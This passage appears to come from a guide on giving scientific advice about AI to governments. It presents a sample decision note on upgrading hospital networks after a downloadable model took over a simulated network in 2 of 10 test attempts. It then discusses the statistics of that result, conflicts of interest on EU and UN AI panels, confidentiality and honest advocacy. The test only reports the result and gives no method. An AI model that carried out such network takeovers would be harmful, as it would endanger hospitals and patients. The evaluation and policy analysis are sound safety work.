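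This gives 1.7% for the 40 exposed hospitals and 8.3% for the others. The whole interval is above 1.7%, so the evidence supports upgrading the exposed hospitals now. But 8.3% is well inside the interval, so it is worth running more tests before deciding whether to upgrade the others.

| Part of the note | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | Should the ministry pay for hospital network upgrades in January instead of July? Hospitals need an answer by Friday. |
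| Finding | A new model that anyone can download took over a simulated hospital network in 2 of 10 attempts. The true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. |
| Options | A: keep the July date for all 200 hospitals, at no extra cost. B: upgrade the 40 most exposed in January, for £0.5 million. C: upgrade all 200 in January, for £3 million. |
| Advice | Choose B now. Decide about the other 160 in two weeks, after 40 more attempts on a network with active defences. |
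| Confidence | High that the model can sometimes take over an undefended network. Low in the exact rate, which is probably lower in real hospitals. The forecasts of attacks and losses are rough. |
| What would change the advice | Eight or more successes in the new tests would support C. No successes would support leaving the other 160 until July. A much lower forecast of attacks would weaken the case for B. |
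| Interests | A competitor of the model's developer funds a fifth of the testers' research. It has not seen this note. |

The testers should choose these cut-offs before they run the new tests. No successes in 40 attempts would put the true rate below about 7% with 95% confidence, which is under the 8.3% threshold. Eight successes would give an interval from 9% to 36%, which is above it. With one to seven successes, the ministry would have to decide without knowing whether the true rate is above or below the threshold.

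A note that reported only "a 20% success rate" would have made option C look obviously right, because the expected loss at that rate is £12 million, four times the cost of upgrading every hospital early. The advice is also based only on money. A minister who gives more weight to delayed treatment could reasonably choose C, and the researchers could not object on the basis of their test results.

### Conflicts of interest

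Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, taken its money or relied on it for access to its models. Excluding all of them would leave few experts, so advisory bodies usually exclude some of them and have the rest disclose their ties.

The EU panel's rules most directly cover members' own jobs and contracts, but a member's organisation may also work with a developer. For example, panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which agreed in November to assess OpenAI's models. This is not evidence of bias, and the Commission can consider such links when it assigns tasks. A simple safeguard would be to keep members off tasks about any company their organisation works with. People who work for companies can instead seek a place on the EU's Advisory Forum. Its 174 members come from industry, academia and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European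 Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026).

The UN panel discloses less about its funding and its members' interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. The report also included no declarations of members' interests, whereas the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They disclose that Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating it.

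Governments can also have interests in a panel's conclusions. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert Russia nominated to the UN's AI panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says the panel's founding document did not specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on detailed principles.

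Disclosure rules can also miss money from industry. Witnesses from outside government who testify to the US House of Representatives must disclose related federal grants and foreign government funding, but the rule does not specifically require them to list research grants from AI companies. Anthropic was among the backers of UK AISI's Alignment Project, so even a grant from a government programme can include a developer's money. A useful disclosure would include the amount, whether the funder saw the work before publication, and whether the funder could block or change it. It would also include free access to models, because a developer can withdraw that access.

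### Confidentiality and advocacy

Confidential advice can draw on evidence that a company would not let anyone publish, but fewer people can check the advice. When the EU panel obtains a company's documents, only the member leading the task and two contributors may read them. If an alert relied on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 members needed to approve it would vote without reading them. Private briefings have a similar weakness, since nobody outside the room can correct a mistake. Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing their method and as much of the result as they safely can.

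Some bodies, such as the UN panel, avoid recommending policies, while others have the job of recommending them. The European Group on Ethics, for example, gives the European Commission policy recommendations, either on request or on its own initiative (Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*). Individual researchers may recommend policies or avoid doing so, but officials need to know whether they are getting a recommendation.

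Whittlestone writes openly as an advocate in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*. She suggests trying to increase political interest in AI safety, finding measures that also serve a government's other goals, and preparing proposals for when interest rises. For instance, crisis planning could appeal to a government that cares about cyberattacks but not about loss of control. She insists that the other benefit be real and that advocates not disguise a safety policy as something else.

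Researchers should present the same evidence to every audience. Someone who tells a safety minister that a model's success rate "could be as high as 56%" and an economic minister that it "could be as low as 3%" misleads both, even though neither statement is false. Researchers can argue openly for a particular rule, as long as they give everyone the full interval and report results that weaken their case.
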